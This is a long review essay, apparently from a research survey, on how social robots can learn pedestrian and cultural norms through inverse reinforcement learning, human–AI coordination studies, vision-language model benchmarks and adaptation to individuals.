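Even an enormous dataset can leave the norm undetermined. Suppose people in a hospital corridor 2.4 metres wide always pass each other with 1.2 metres between the centres of their bodies. They may be following a norm about distance. Or they may simply be using the spare room, with each person walking down the middle of their own half, which in this corridor also puts them 1.2 metres apart. If *d* is the distance between them and *w* the width of the corridor, the reward could contain both explanations:

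reward = −a × |d − 1.2| − b × |d − w/2|

The weight *a* is the strength of the norm, and *b* is the strength of the preference for the middle of one's half. When *w* is 2.4, the two terms differ only in their weights, and the reward becomes −(a + b) × |d − 1.2|. The recordings can therefore determine only the sum of *a* and *b*. The values a = 5 and b = 0 fit them exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 5, and more recordings from the same corridor would not distinguish the two.

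Now the hospital sends the robot to an old wing where the corridor is 1.6 metres wide. If the robot has learned only the preference for the middle, it passes people at 0.8 metres. If it has learned only the distance norm, it tries to keep 1.2 metres away. This is impossible because a person and a robot each half a metre wide can have their centres at most 1.1 metres apart, so the robot has to stay against the wall or wait at the entrance until the corridor is clear. A robot that learned only the preference will be rude if people do have a distance norm, and one that learned only the norm will be a nuisance if they don't.

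Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that finding the exact weights is an ill-posed problem, since many sets of weights explain the same behaviour. Setting every weight to zero, for example, makes all paths equally good, including the recorded ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates such trivial cases from the more serious kind seen in the corridor, where two different rewards both explain what people did. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) claims that the maximum-entropy principle ensures a unique solution. This is true of the path probabilities but not of the weights, since in the corridor every pair of weights with the same sum produces the same probabilities. Rolland and colleagues state that none of the usual methods for choosing one reward is guaranteed to find the true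 one.

The remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Rolland and colleagues build on a result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) to determine when two demonstrators are enough. If there are *n* situations, observing one demonstrator leaves *n* numbers in the reward undetermined. A second demonstrator with the same reward, acting where the same actions have different consequences, adds equations that constrain those numbers. If only one number remains free, the reward is known except for an added constant, which affects no decision. For the hospital, this would mean also recording people in the old wing. If they pass at 0.8 metres there, they keep their distance in the wide corridor because it has room to spare. If they wait for each other instead, they probably keep that distance because of a norm.

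Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if the situation includes something that changes independently of everyone's actions, such as the weather. They also show that a robot can sometimes do without full identification, because a reward that fits two environments may lead to the best behaviour in a third. They checked these results in numerical experiments rather than on robots, and the theory assumes that demonstrators act optimally apart from some random variation.

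It also assumes that the demonstrators share one reward, which matters for the plan to collect data everywhere. Suppose the wide corridor is in Michigan and the narrow one is in Osaka. If people pass closer together in Osaka, the cause could be the building or a Japanese norm, and the recordings alone wouldn't show which. To separate the two, researchers need recordings from corridors of several widths in each country, in both light and heavy traffic.

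### Three principles from 3,456 games

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for principles behind human behaviour and tested whether agents that used those principles did better than agents that copied people. In their study, 96 adults played a computer game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing at right angles. Players could only speed up or slow down. They started with 50 points, lost about 17 for each second spent changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. If they collided, both lost their points and received a penalty, 150 for the pedestrian and 100 for the vehicle. A game lasted about six seconds, and players did not know whether their opponent was a person or a program. The study recorded 3,456 games between people.

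The researchers sorted these games by the two players' combined score and compared the good ones with the bad. In the best games, one player sped up while the other held a steady speed and let them go first, whereas in the worst games neither gave way. Yang and colleagues derived three principles from the comparison.

They call the first outcome predictability, because in good games it soon becomes clear who will cross first. To measure this, they trained a network to estimate at each moment the probabilities *p* of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and calculated the entropy:

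h = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. When entropy was summed over the length of each game, a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best games from the rest.

Value alignment means that one player presses ahead while the other gives way. Yang and colleagues measured it with an angle for each player, from 0° for caring only about oneself to 90° for caring only about the other. They calculated the angle from both players' progress and speed, so it describes how people moved, not what they felt. In good games the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both players raced and higher when both held back.

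Finally, advantage awareness means that the player with the advantage tends to go first and the other accepts this. The advantage could come from starting closer or faster. The vehicle also had a smaller collision penalty, and it went first more often even when neither player had a better start.

Yang and colleagues then tested five language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over a player for two seconds at 6,924 moments from the recorded games, while the opponent moved as recorded. When given only a description of the game, three of the five had a higher estimated collision risk than the human players and were no more likely to cross first. Asking the models to predict the opponent's intention before acting made little difference. Telling them to prioritise avoiding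 collisions over crossing reduced the risk but made them overly cautious. When the prompt contained the three principles, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower estimated collision risk than the human players and were still as likely to cross first.

For the live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to reproduce DeepSeek's decisions under each kind of prompt. Another 24 people each played 72 games against these agents. Humans and the agent trained on the three principles had a combined score 43 per cent higher than human pairs, and nearly four times as high as humans and the baseline agent, whose prompt only described the game. The humans also scored highest with the agent trained on the principles, averaging 68 points.

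The agent with the principles beat the risk-averse agent by only 12 per cent in combined score. Yang and colleagues' published individual scores imply that human pairs averaged about 83 points out of a possible 150, which puts the agent with the principles at about 119 and the risk-averse one at about 106. An agent that had only learned to avoid collisions, each of which lost a pair 250 points, therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain over human pairs. Human pairs were also fairly easy to beat, because Yang and colleagues paid participants by final ranking, which gave them a reason to compete.

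### Why the copies did worse

Yang and colleagues also trained four agents by behaviour cloning on the human games. One learned from all the games, two from progressively better selections, and one only from the best. These agents played against each other and against the language-model agents, but not against people. None matched the agent with the principles, and the one trained only on the best games did worse than the other three.

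Yang and colleagues say this agent did poorly because it never learned to recover when coordination failed. In its training data, someone always gave way early, so it had no examples of an opponent who kept accelerating. When it met one, each poor response could lead to another unfamiliar situation. In the less successful games, players raced and then braked in time. The agent also had fewer games to learn from, which may partly explain its poor result. Another way to address the failure to recover is to train agents with many different partners, as researchers do for zero-shot coordination (working well with a partner never met in training). SCAND's drivers set out to behave considerately throughout, so a robot trained on their journeys may be similarly unprepared for encounters that start badly.

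An agent that copies all the games has a different problem, because it also learns the average player's mistakes. The principles came from comparing high-scoring games with low-scoring ones, but an agent that copies every game never uses the scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating trajectories cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Their results support this for behaviour cloning, but they did not test inverse reinforcement learning, which also tries to explain people's actions rather than just copy them.

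A further experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to it. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one rewarded for its own performance and the other also penalised for high entropy and for angles that did not add up to 90°. These penalties are weighted features, like those in Ziebart's formula, but Yang and colleagues tuned the weights by trial and error instead of inferring them from demonstrations. The second agent achieved the highest combined score of the ten agents compared. However, its reward also included both players' expected scores and a doubled penalty for collision risk, neither of which is one of the three principles, so the result cannot be attributed to those principles alone.

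The setting also limits the result. The experiment was a keyboard game at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with no comparison between cultures, and players could not step sideways or see each other's faces. The live agents had learned from the decisions of a language model, DeepSeek, so their success may come partly from DeepSeek's earlier training. The prompt with the principles also included running values for the entropy and the angles, and advice on when to accelerate, which the other prompts lacked.

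Still, the three principles came from records of what people did, not from a list of stated norms. The study therefore counts against copying trajectories, but not against learning from behaviour. It does not settle which regularities a robot ought to adopt. The prompt allowed the vehicle to be more assertive because it would lose less in a collision. People did play that way, but a hospital robot that followed the same rule would leave the frailest patients to get out of its way. On the definition Malle and colleagues use, a regularity is a norm only if the community also demands it.

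## The case for taking norms from pretrained language and vision models

A camera records what people do, but seldom what they expect of one another. People write many of these expectations down in etiquette guides, staff handbooks, novels and complaints about strangers. A language model trained on enough of this text may have learned norms that people break so rarely that a robot could watch them for months without seeing a violation. A vision-language model is trained on images as well as text, so it can describe a scene and answer questions about it. A robot can query such a model about which norms apply to the scene its camera shows.

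The main attraction of pretrained models is that they bring broad cultural knowledge to scenes nobody planned for. SCAND, by contrast, covers one city, and Malle and colleagues collected norms for eight everyday scenes. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither hand-written rules nor labelled data could cover ordinary encounters, where the same gesture may invite a robot closer or signal discomfort. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, are more doubtful, because web data contain few examples of reasoning about norms in physical situations. A model might correctly classify pushing past a visitor as rude but be unable to determine how close counts as pushing.

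### From camera image to movement

In the Madrid corridor, the model first has to recognise that two visitors are talking and a trolley is coming. Models are often better at naming objects than at recognising what people do with them. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, reports that LaViLa, a model trained on millions of clips of people handling things, scored 74 per cent on nouns but only 47 per cent on verbs. Training aimed at improving verb recognition raised a variant's verb score by 34 points. A robot needs to recognise actions because it should respond differently to a nurse holding a door open and a nurse closing it.

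A written description also leaves things out. EgoNormia, a test by Rezaei and colleagues, has 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. For each question, the model must choose the most appropriate next action for that person from five options, and the reason for it. GPT-4o got both right 18 per cent of the time when given only the questions, 21 per cent when also given another model's description of the scene, and 40 per cent when given the video. But o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, rose from 15 to 42 per cent when given a description but no video, so some of GPT-4o's shortfall with descriptions came from how it used the text.

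Next, the model has to identify which norms apply. A picture of a hospital corridor may not show whether the hospital is in Spain or Singapore, so someone has to supply the location. Even with a correct description, the model may pick the wrong norm or give it too much weight. When Rezaei and colleagues examined models' reasoning on 100 questions, they attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception, so better cameras alone would not fix most of them.

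Finally, a program has to turn the answer into movement. One way is to add a penalty to the planner's calculation. Suppose each extra metre adds a penalty of 1 and the way round the two visitors is 4 metres longer. The robot will push between them if doing so adds a penalty of 3, but go round if it adds 5. The model's statement that pushing through is "impolite" does not determine which penalty to use.

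The program can also treat the norm as a constraint. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) proposes using models to describe undesirable situations and summarise rules against them, to form a written constitution for the robot. Such rules can cover far more than a few hand-written laws. But a model still has to judge whether an action breaks a rule, so the constraint is only as reliable as that judgement. Too many prohibitions could also leave the robot unable to move in a crowded corridor. The simplest option is to have the model choose from a short list of actions, such as approaching or leaving, but the list does not specify the robot's speed or which side it should take.

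Yang and colleagues found language models too slow to play their six-second crossing game live, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that the long reasoning that improves norm judgements usually takes too long for a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a smaller Google DeepMind model that runs on the robot itself, for uses that cannot tolerate network delay. A robot could also ask the model for a ward's norms when it enters and store the answers. This would work for norms about beds and visiting hours, but not for unforeseen events, which were one reason to use a pretrained model.

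### A rubbish bin in a university café

Bu and colleagues tried the menu approach on recordings of a real robot, a rubbish barrel on a motorised base. For five days, a researcher posing as a student used a joystick to steer it around a university café at lunchtime. The researcher had it approach people from behind or interrupt their conversations, to provoke as many kinds of reaction as possible. The robot approached people 106 times, and 42 of those approaches ended with someone throwing rubbish into it. Two experienced operators then marked the moments when people's behaviour showed whether the robot should approach or leave.

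The automatic version works as follows.

1. A small program watches for someone glancing at the robot, or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres of someone who has not looked at it.
2. It outlines that person in a short video clip and sends the clip to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model.
3. The model writes five separate logs of what the person did and infers from each whether the person wants to interact.
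4. The program measures disagreement as 1 minus the share of the most common answer. If three of the five answers are "yes", the disagreement is 0.4.
5. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the robot keeps probing, which means that it continues to signal that it is available and watches for a clearer response. Otherwise the model chooses between approaching, leaving and probing.

Bu and colleagues replayed 30 encounters from two days they had not used to train the glance detector. The program queried the model 129 times, about a quarter of the 487 queries needed to ask about every visible person every two seconds. This is a smaller reduction than the order of magnitude they report. The glance detector picked the right moment for 43 of 53 people, whereas a rule based only on distance did so for 18.

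After a glance, the model chose an appropriate action in 80 of 108 clips (74 per cent). Its log of what the person had done was accurate in only 65, so in at least 15 clips it chose the right action with an inaccurate log. Bu and colleagues value the logs because people can inspect them, but an inaccurate log can conceal that the right action was a lucky guess. In 12 of the 28 clips with wrong actions, the robot was uncertain and kept probing although the person's signal was clear.

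These figures are encouraging for a model with no training for the task, but they are provisional. One of the operators who labelled the recordings also judged the model's answers, and Bu and colleagues did not compare the model's actions with those of a simple rule. Because the encounters were recordings, nobody could react to what the model chose. Bu and colleagues also did not assess real-time performance, and the clips include two seconds after the glance, so a robot would have to wait at least that long. The delay matters little in a café, because people who want to be left alone tend to repeat the signal if the robot keeps coming, but a nurse running down a corridor may not have time to do so.

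### Norm judgement in physical scenes

In 2025, the best model on EgoNormia, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason in 54 per cent of questions, compared with 92 per cent for people. The human score is high partly because two people had checked each question and the researchers had resolved their disagreements, which left less room for dispute than there is in real encounters.

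Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *EgoGapBench* that Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action in 67 per cent of 543 EgoNormia questions about scenes with other people in them. Its predecessor scored 59 per cent on the full set. This is weak evidence of progress, because GPT-4o scored 57 per cent on the same selection but 45 per cent on the full set in 2025. Evidently, either the selected questions were easier or the researchers asked them in a way that made them easier.

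They then replaced the fifth option, "none of the above", either with an action from an unrelated video or with something another person in the scene was doing.

| Fifth option | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o chose the fifth option | Gemini 3 Flash correct | Gemini 3 Flash chose the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 57% | 11% | 67% | 3% |
| Action from an unrelated video | 58% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
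| Action of another person in the scene | 42% | 35% | 32% | 52% |

On more than half the questions, Gemini chose what somebody else was doing. Malle and colleagues had worried that robots that learn by watching might confuse roles in a similar way. A hospital robot that made this mistake might help lift a patient because the nurses were doing so.

EgoGapBench tests for the confusion directly. In one of its 1,000 questions, the viewer stands behind home plate in a baseball game, where the umpire belongs, and the wrong answers include holding the bat. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 66 per cent right, compared with about 30 per cent for guessing. A person who answered 200 of the questions got 95 per cent. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the person when the right answer was to watch or wait (94 per cent), but got only 51 per cent when it was to do something. Telling models not to copy other people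 helped but did not close the gap. Jung and colleagues found that the tendency to copy weakens in more capable models, so later ones may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can identify what a person in that position should do. A robot may need to do something else, such as standing outside the queue while it waits for a lift.

The ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind concern physical danger more than manners. The version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tests whether models can judge the risk of injury from text and video, and whether they respect a particular robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke such limits in at least 30 per cent of cases. Those models date from 2025. Google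 DeepMind (2026) claims in its model card that Gemini Robotics ER 2, its newer robot-reasoning model, is significantly better at following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. Parada also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when unsure, but her announcement gives no scores.

In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise many safety tests for checking only whether a model follows a rule or can label an action safe or unsafe. Their test combines 1,092 tasks about a single moment with 540 that unfold over several steps. The same criticism applies to tests of norms, since a robot that has correctly judged a corridor too crowded to enter still has to decide what to do instead.

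### Two text-only studies of cultural norms

Researchers have tested knowledge of cultural norms mainly in text. NormAd, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether models could judge if behaviour was socially acceptable, given varying amounts of information about local norms. The models struggled when they weren't told the norm. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) argue in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* that such question-and-answer tests, including a successor to NormAd called CultureForest, cannot show whether a model picks up unstated norms from the people it deals with.

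Their text-only simulation has 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a small language model tries to obtain something from a character played by a larger model. The character refuses unless the small model follows the appropriate norms, which it isn't given. After at most four exchanges, the larger model gives the small model a reputation score of +1 for following the norms, 0 for partly following them or −1 for violating them.

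In the most successful variant, the small model then reads the conversation and its score, and writes down general norms, such as presenting a business card with both hands. It retrieves these notes when it next meets a similar situation. All six models improved with this memory, and the best, Gemma4-E4B, went from an average of 0.13 to 0.34:

| Gemma4-E4B | China | France | Japan | New Zealand | Saudi Arabia |
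|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| With memory | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Part of this gain came from seeing the same scenarios again. Gemma4-E4B improved by only 0.12 in scenarios it had never seen. Updating the memory after every turn of the conversation worked less well, perhaps because a single remark is unreliable evidence of a norm. The models also received a score after every encounter, an advantage that robots lack because a pedestrian they have annoyed usually just walks on.

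Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, again use only text but divide the work between two models. A generator reads a request and writes down the norms that apply, then a second, unmodified model uses the request and the norms to answer. If a traveller asks about sunscreen, for example, the generator may add a norm about modest dress, and the answer then covers clothing too. To train the generator, Zhang and colleagues placed 610 norms from 124 countries and regions in invented scenes. In some, people obeyed the norm; in others, they broke it or had not yet acted. This was meant to teach the generator to separate what people do from what others expect of them.

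On SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with known cultural norms, the generator raised the share of answers that mentioned at least one correct norm from 52 to 77 per cent. The share rose for all fourteen answering models tested. But the generator's special training explains little of the gain. An untrained generator no larger than the answering model reached 75 per cent, and when two people scored answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained generator that had seen three examples did as well as the trained one. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for the norms in a separate step before the answer. Training helped more with keeping out irrelevant norms.

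This division would let staff read and correct the generated norms before a robot used them, as those who favour stated norms recommend. However, the generator does not output a confidence level or resolve conflicts between norms, so it would not settle what the robot should do in the Madrid corridor. The generator also adds a model call, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the delay.

### Uneven knowledge and stereotypes

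Pretrained models perform better on some cultures' norms than on others. Across all the models and methods that Liu and colleagues tried, scores were highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan. Liu and colleagues suggest that biases in the training data may be responsible, though the New Zealand norms may have been easier to follow. Memory raised scores in every country but did not remove the gap. A company that tested its robot only in Auckland could overestimate how well it would behave in Osaka.

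Supporters can reply that every other method has gaps too, and that a model can learn norms it has never read about. Liu and colleagues tested the second claim with invented norms, such as showing respect to children instead of elders. With memory, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03. The gain is large, but it comes from only 15 scenarios, and the model still violated the norms about as often as it followed them.

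Stereotyping may be harder to correct, because a stereotype can look like cultural knowledge. Liu and colleagues used a current model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to write their scenarios from norms that people had collected. Reviewers from the cultures concerned found stereotypes in about a tenth of the 100 scenarios they checked, mostly in the roles given to Japanese women. Zhang and colleagues warn that generated norms can present a country as uniform, turn a common practice into an obligation, or perpetuate discrimination.

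A robot can turn such assumptions into unequal treatment. Unlike the badge scanner on S.E.A.G.R., the greeting robot, a vision-language model takes in skin colour, clothing and age with every image. These may influence its answer without appearing in its log, and staff cannot delete an unrecorded preference as they could a prejudiced norm in a written list. If the café robot approached one group of customers less readily than another, no single encounter would reveal it. Bu and colleagues report accuracy only for all customers together. To find such a bias, they would need to show the model similar scenes with different people and compare its choices.

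### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Liu and colleagues also compared the norms that the models wrote down with the real ones. In the Gemma family, the smaller model's notes were about as close to the real norms as the larger model's, but with memory it scored only 0.16, compared with the larger model's 0.34. They conclude that smaller models can infer a norm without acting on it. The evidence is thin, because in the Qwen family the smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one. The comparison between countries gives some further support, since most models recovered Chinese norms more accurately than New Zealand ones but behaved better in the New Zealand scenarios.

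Simulated robots show a similar gap when they face hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several tests from 2024 and 2025, set mostly in simulated households. In one, agents refused only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. In another, models that were good at perceiving a scene still refused almost none. In a third, prompting agents to think about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

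In Liu's simulation, "acting" meant writing the next line of a conversation, but a robot also has to convert the norm into motion. Google DeepMind's system uses one model to reason about the scene and plan, and another to turn images and instructions into motor commands. The first may plan for the robot to pass behind the visitors without hurrying them, but the second can produce that movement only if it has learned what it looks like at walking speed. Google DeepMind does not treat such judgements as a substitute for certified protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters their operating area, and cautions that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

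One way to narrow the gap is to train smaller models on the large model's judgements so that they can run on the robot, as Bu and colleagues suggest. Yang and colleagues trained fast networks on DeepSeek's decisions in much the same way. A small network could respond to the running nurse in time, but it would probably inherit the large model's stereotypes and its weaker grasp of some cultures.

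## The case for adapting to the individuals present

A robot could know every British custom and still misjudge a British person. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* describes a robot that talks to an elderly man about the war on the assumption that he will be interested because he is British. He may have lost a brother in the war, or he may prefer to talk about football. A robot that detected him changing the subject could drop the topic without knowing anything about Britain.

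Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2022), in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object that roboticists habitually equate culture with nationality. This ignores subcultures, hides differences within a country, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. S.E.A.G.R., the greeting robot that looks up nationality from a badge, would bow to a Japanese nurse who had spent fifteen years on a Madrid ward and greeted everyone there as her colleagues did. Ornelas and colleagues conclude that nobody can program cultural behaviour explicitly, because it arises from interaction, and that a robot needs the abilities to take part in that interaction. Their objections don't support so strong a conclusion, because the staff can still write down some of a ward's customs even though nationality may be a poor guide to them.

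Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee argued for "culturally robust" robots, which respond to the practices they encounter, as an alternative to robots designed for a given culture. Designing for a given culture relies on a fixed picture of what people in a country want, and that picture goes out of date as customs change. Šabanović has also argued that robots and societies shape each other, so a robot built around a ward's present habits could make those habits obsolete.

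Adaptive robots often start with a cultural default and revise it. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), a paper from the CARESSES project on robots for older people, proposes starting from experts' knowledge of care across cultures and from Hofstede's dimensions, which score whole countries on traits such as individualism. The robot adds information about the user's cultural group, then refines these assumptions using cues from the user's behaviour. How well this works depends on how the robot learns from a person and how readily it revises the default.

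### Corrections and questions

The simplest way to correct a robot is to tell it what to do differently. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that turns such statements into written rules, and the rules into weights for speed, route length, and distance from people and obstacles. In the user study, participants judged whether the rules and the explanations of the weights reflected their wishes, but the robot did not act on the rules or weights. A separate evaluation covered the robot's movements.

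People can also push the robot. Many robot arms yield to a push and return to their planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again next time. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goals. As in inverse reinforcement learning, their robot scores paths by weighted features, such as height above the table. After a push it updates the weights:

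new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If someone presses down on an arm that is carrying a mug too high, the robot increases the weight on staying near the table and carries the mug lower for the rest of the task.

In a first study, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks. They used less force and spent less time than with an arm that yielded without learning. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning arm any more predictable. The experimenters chose the correct path and showed it to the participants, so the study is weak evidence of how well people can convey their own preferences.

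A push usually changes more than the person intends. Someone lowering the arm may also tilt the mug, and the robot may then learn to carry it at an angle. In a second study with twelve people, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the feature that changed most. Compared with a robot that updated everything at once, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction and learned better when both height and tilt needed correcting, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong.

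Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest correcting a robot by moving the objects around it instead of its arm. When a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup beside the laptop and takes a longer path, so any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. If the person instead replays the original motion and moves only the laptop until the motion is acceptable, only the laptop's position can explain the difference. In simulated scenes with a cup next to the laptop, no program could learn from arm corrections that the laptop was the object that mattered. One program did learn this from moved objects, but it relied on hand-built descriptions of how objects relate to the arm. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

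A robot can also show a person two paths and ask which one they prefer. It then favours weights that give the chosen path the higher score. A good question compares paths that differ in something the robot is unsure about. *CRED* (2026) presents a method for designing these questions and the scenes they use. After six questions per task, the method generally recovered the intended preferences better than two others, and participants found its questions easier to judge. But here too the experimenters had specified the preferred behaviour, such as keeping an arm away from electronics.

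### Inferring which side a person will take

Most people in a corridor will neither push the robot nor answer its questions, so it has to learn from how they walk. Suppose the robot in Singapore starts out 90 per cent sure that an approaching person will pass on the left. She moves to her right. A move like this is four times as likely if she intends to pass on the right as if she intends to pass on the left. Bayes' rule then gives

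odds of left after the move = odds of left before the move × 1/4

The starting odds are 9 to 1. After one move they are 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and after a second they are 9 to 16, or 36 per cent. A robot that starts out 99 per cent sure needs four such moves before it favours the right:

| Moves to the right | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% | Starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
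| 1 | 27% | 69% | 96% |
| 2 | 9% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 61% |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 28% |

A strong cultural default is therefore slow to correct. If each observation takes half a second and the gap between the robot and the person closes at two metres a second, four observations use up four of the eight metres between them, leaving the robot two seconds to cross to the other side.

The default should be as strong as the local evidence warrants. If 90 per cent of people in the corridor pass on the left, the robot should start from 90 per cent, because a weaker default would make it swerve whenever someone stepped around a puddle. The Japanese obstacle experiment, where at most 63 per cent of walkers turned left, would justify something close to the 60 per cent column. The calculation assumes that each move is independent evidence, but two steps half a second apart may belong to one swerve.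 A robot that counted every camera frame as a new observation would revise its estimate far too quickly.

A robot can also act on such evidence without calculating probabilities. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, give the robot an "opinion" *z*, positive for left and negative for right, which changes at the rate

ż = −d·z + u·tanh(α·z + γ·tan η + b)

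Here η is the angle between the person's heading and the straight line to the robot, *b* is the robot's built-in bias towards one side, and *u* is the robot's attention, which grows as the person approaches. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, and the second strengthens it, within bounds set by the tanh function. While *u* is below d/α, the robot has no strong opinion and goes straight on. Above that value, even a slight preference quickly grows into a decision. A robot with no bias will therefore still pick a side when someone walks straight at it.

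A person's heading can override the robot's bias towards one side. With the values Cathcart and colleagues use in a simulation (γ = 3 and b = 0.5), a heading about nine and a half degrees towards the other side cancels the bias. But once the robot has begun moving to one side, it tends to stay there. In 90 runs, they tested left-biased, right-biased and unbiased robots with a person who went left, went right or ignored the robot, and they report that the robot broke the deadlock as predicted.

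People also change their minds. *SHINE* (2024) describes a real encounter in which a person started to pass a robot on one side, then switched to the other. The robot detected the change and switched too. When their paths crossed, SHINE's robot let people go first about two-thirds of the time, compared with 40 per cent for another planner.

### Learning a partner's strategy during a task

Two people sharing a task can divide the work in many ways, so a robot that joins them must infer more than which side to pass on. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a program that infers its partner's strategy in Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen and fill orders under a time limit.

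1. The researchers record many games between computer players. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses stretches of play into short lists of numbers, from which it predicts the player's next actions. Similar strategies get similar numbers.
2. A clustering program sorts these lists into groups, each of which stands for one type of partner.
3. The researchers generate partners of each type and train TALENTS to work with them, telling it the partner's type. For each type, it learns which actions to favour and which to avoid.
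4. When TALENTS meets a new partner, it gives every type equal weight. Each type predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS acts as if the partner belonged to the type with the greatest weight, observes what the partner actually does, and reduces the weight of the types that had made that action seem unlikely.
5. It then takes a small fraction of the total weight and shares it equally among all the types.

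Step 4 multiplies each type's weight by *p* to the power η, where *p* is the probability of the partner's action under that type and η is a learning rate (not the angle in Cathcart's formula). When η is 1, this is the same Bayesian calculation as in the corridor, except that it starts with no default.

Step 5 keeps the program from becoming too certain. Suppose a robot starts undecided in the corridor and sees ten moves to the left. With Bayes' rule alone, the odds it gives "left" rise to about a million to one, and it would take ten moves to the right to bring them back to even. If it shares out a tenth of the weight after every observation, its belief in "left" never rises above about 94 per cent, and two moves to the right reduce it to 44 per cent, but a stray step also misleads the robot more easily.

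This procedure, called fixed share, is designed to minimise regret. Regret is the program's total prediction error minus the error of the best sequence of types someone could have chosen with hindsight, allowing for a limited number of switches. With fixed share, regret grows more slowly than the length of the game, so the average regret per move shrinks. The paper concludes that, with an entirely new kind of partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the most similar known type. But the guarantee covers prediction errors, and the best response to the most similar type may still suit the partner badly.

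When the researchers replaced the computer partner halfway through a game, TALENTS adjusted, while a version without step 5 kept responding as if to the old partner and scored lower. They then recruited 119 people online, each of whom played three four-minute rounds with different programs. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two programs. GAMMA had also trained with generated partners but did not infer their type, and the other program had learned a single response to the whole population of computer players. Participants found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the single-response program, but the paper reports no such advantage over GAMMA.

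TALENTS did this without training on any human games. But Overcooked involves no physical contact, and the researchers slowed the programs down because people take only three or four actions a second. In a kitchen whose layout fixed each cook's duties, TALENTS also scored lower with computer partners than the program with a single response, so adapting may help less when the roles are already clear. The researchers acknowledge that TALENTS can generalise only to partners who behave like those in its training data. More diverse training partners might widen that range, but a person who fits none of the types would still get the response meant for one of them.

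### Strangers, bystanders and people who adapt too

A robot has almost nothing to adapt to when it first meets someone, and in a public corridor it often never meets them again. Defenders of adapting to individuals can reply that some behaviour suits nearly everyone. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Japan. When someone approached along a straight corridor, the robot moved from the middle to the left, the customary side there, while they were still eight metres apart. Forty-two employees of the company that built the robot rated this version safer and smoother than ones that kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped nearby, giving it averages above five on a seven-point scale. All four versions passed on the left, so the result supports moving early and visibly but does not test the choice of side.

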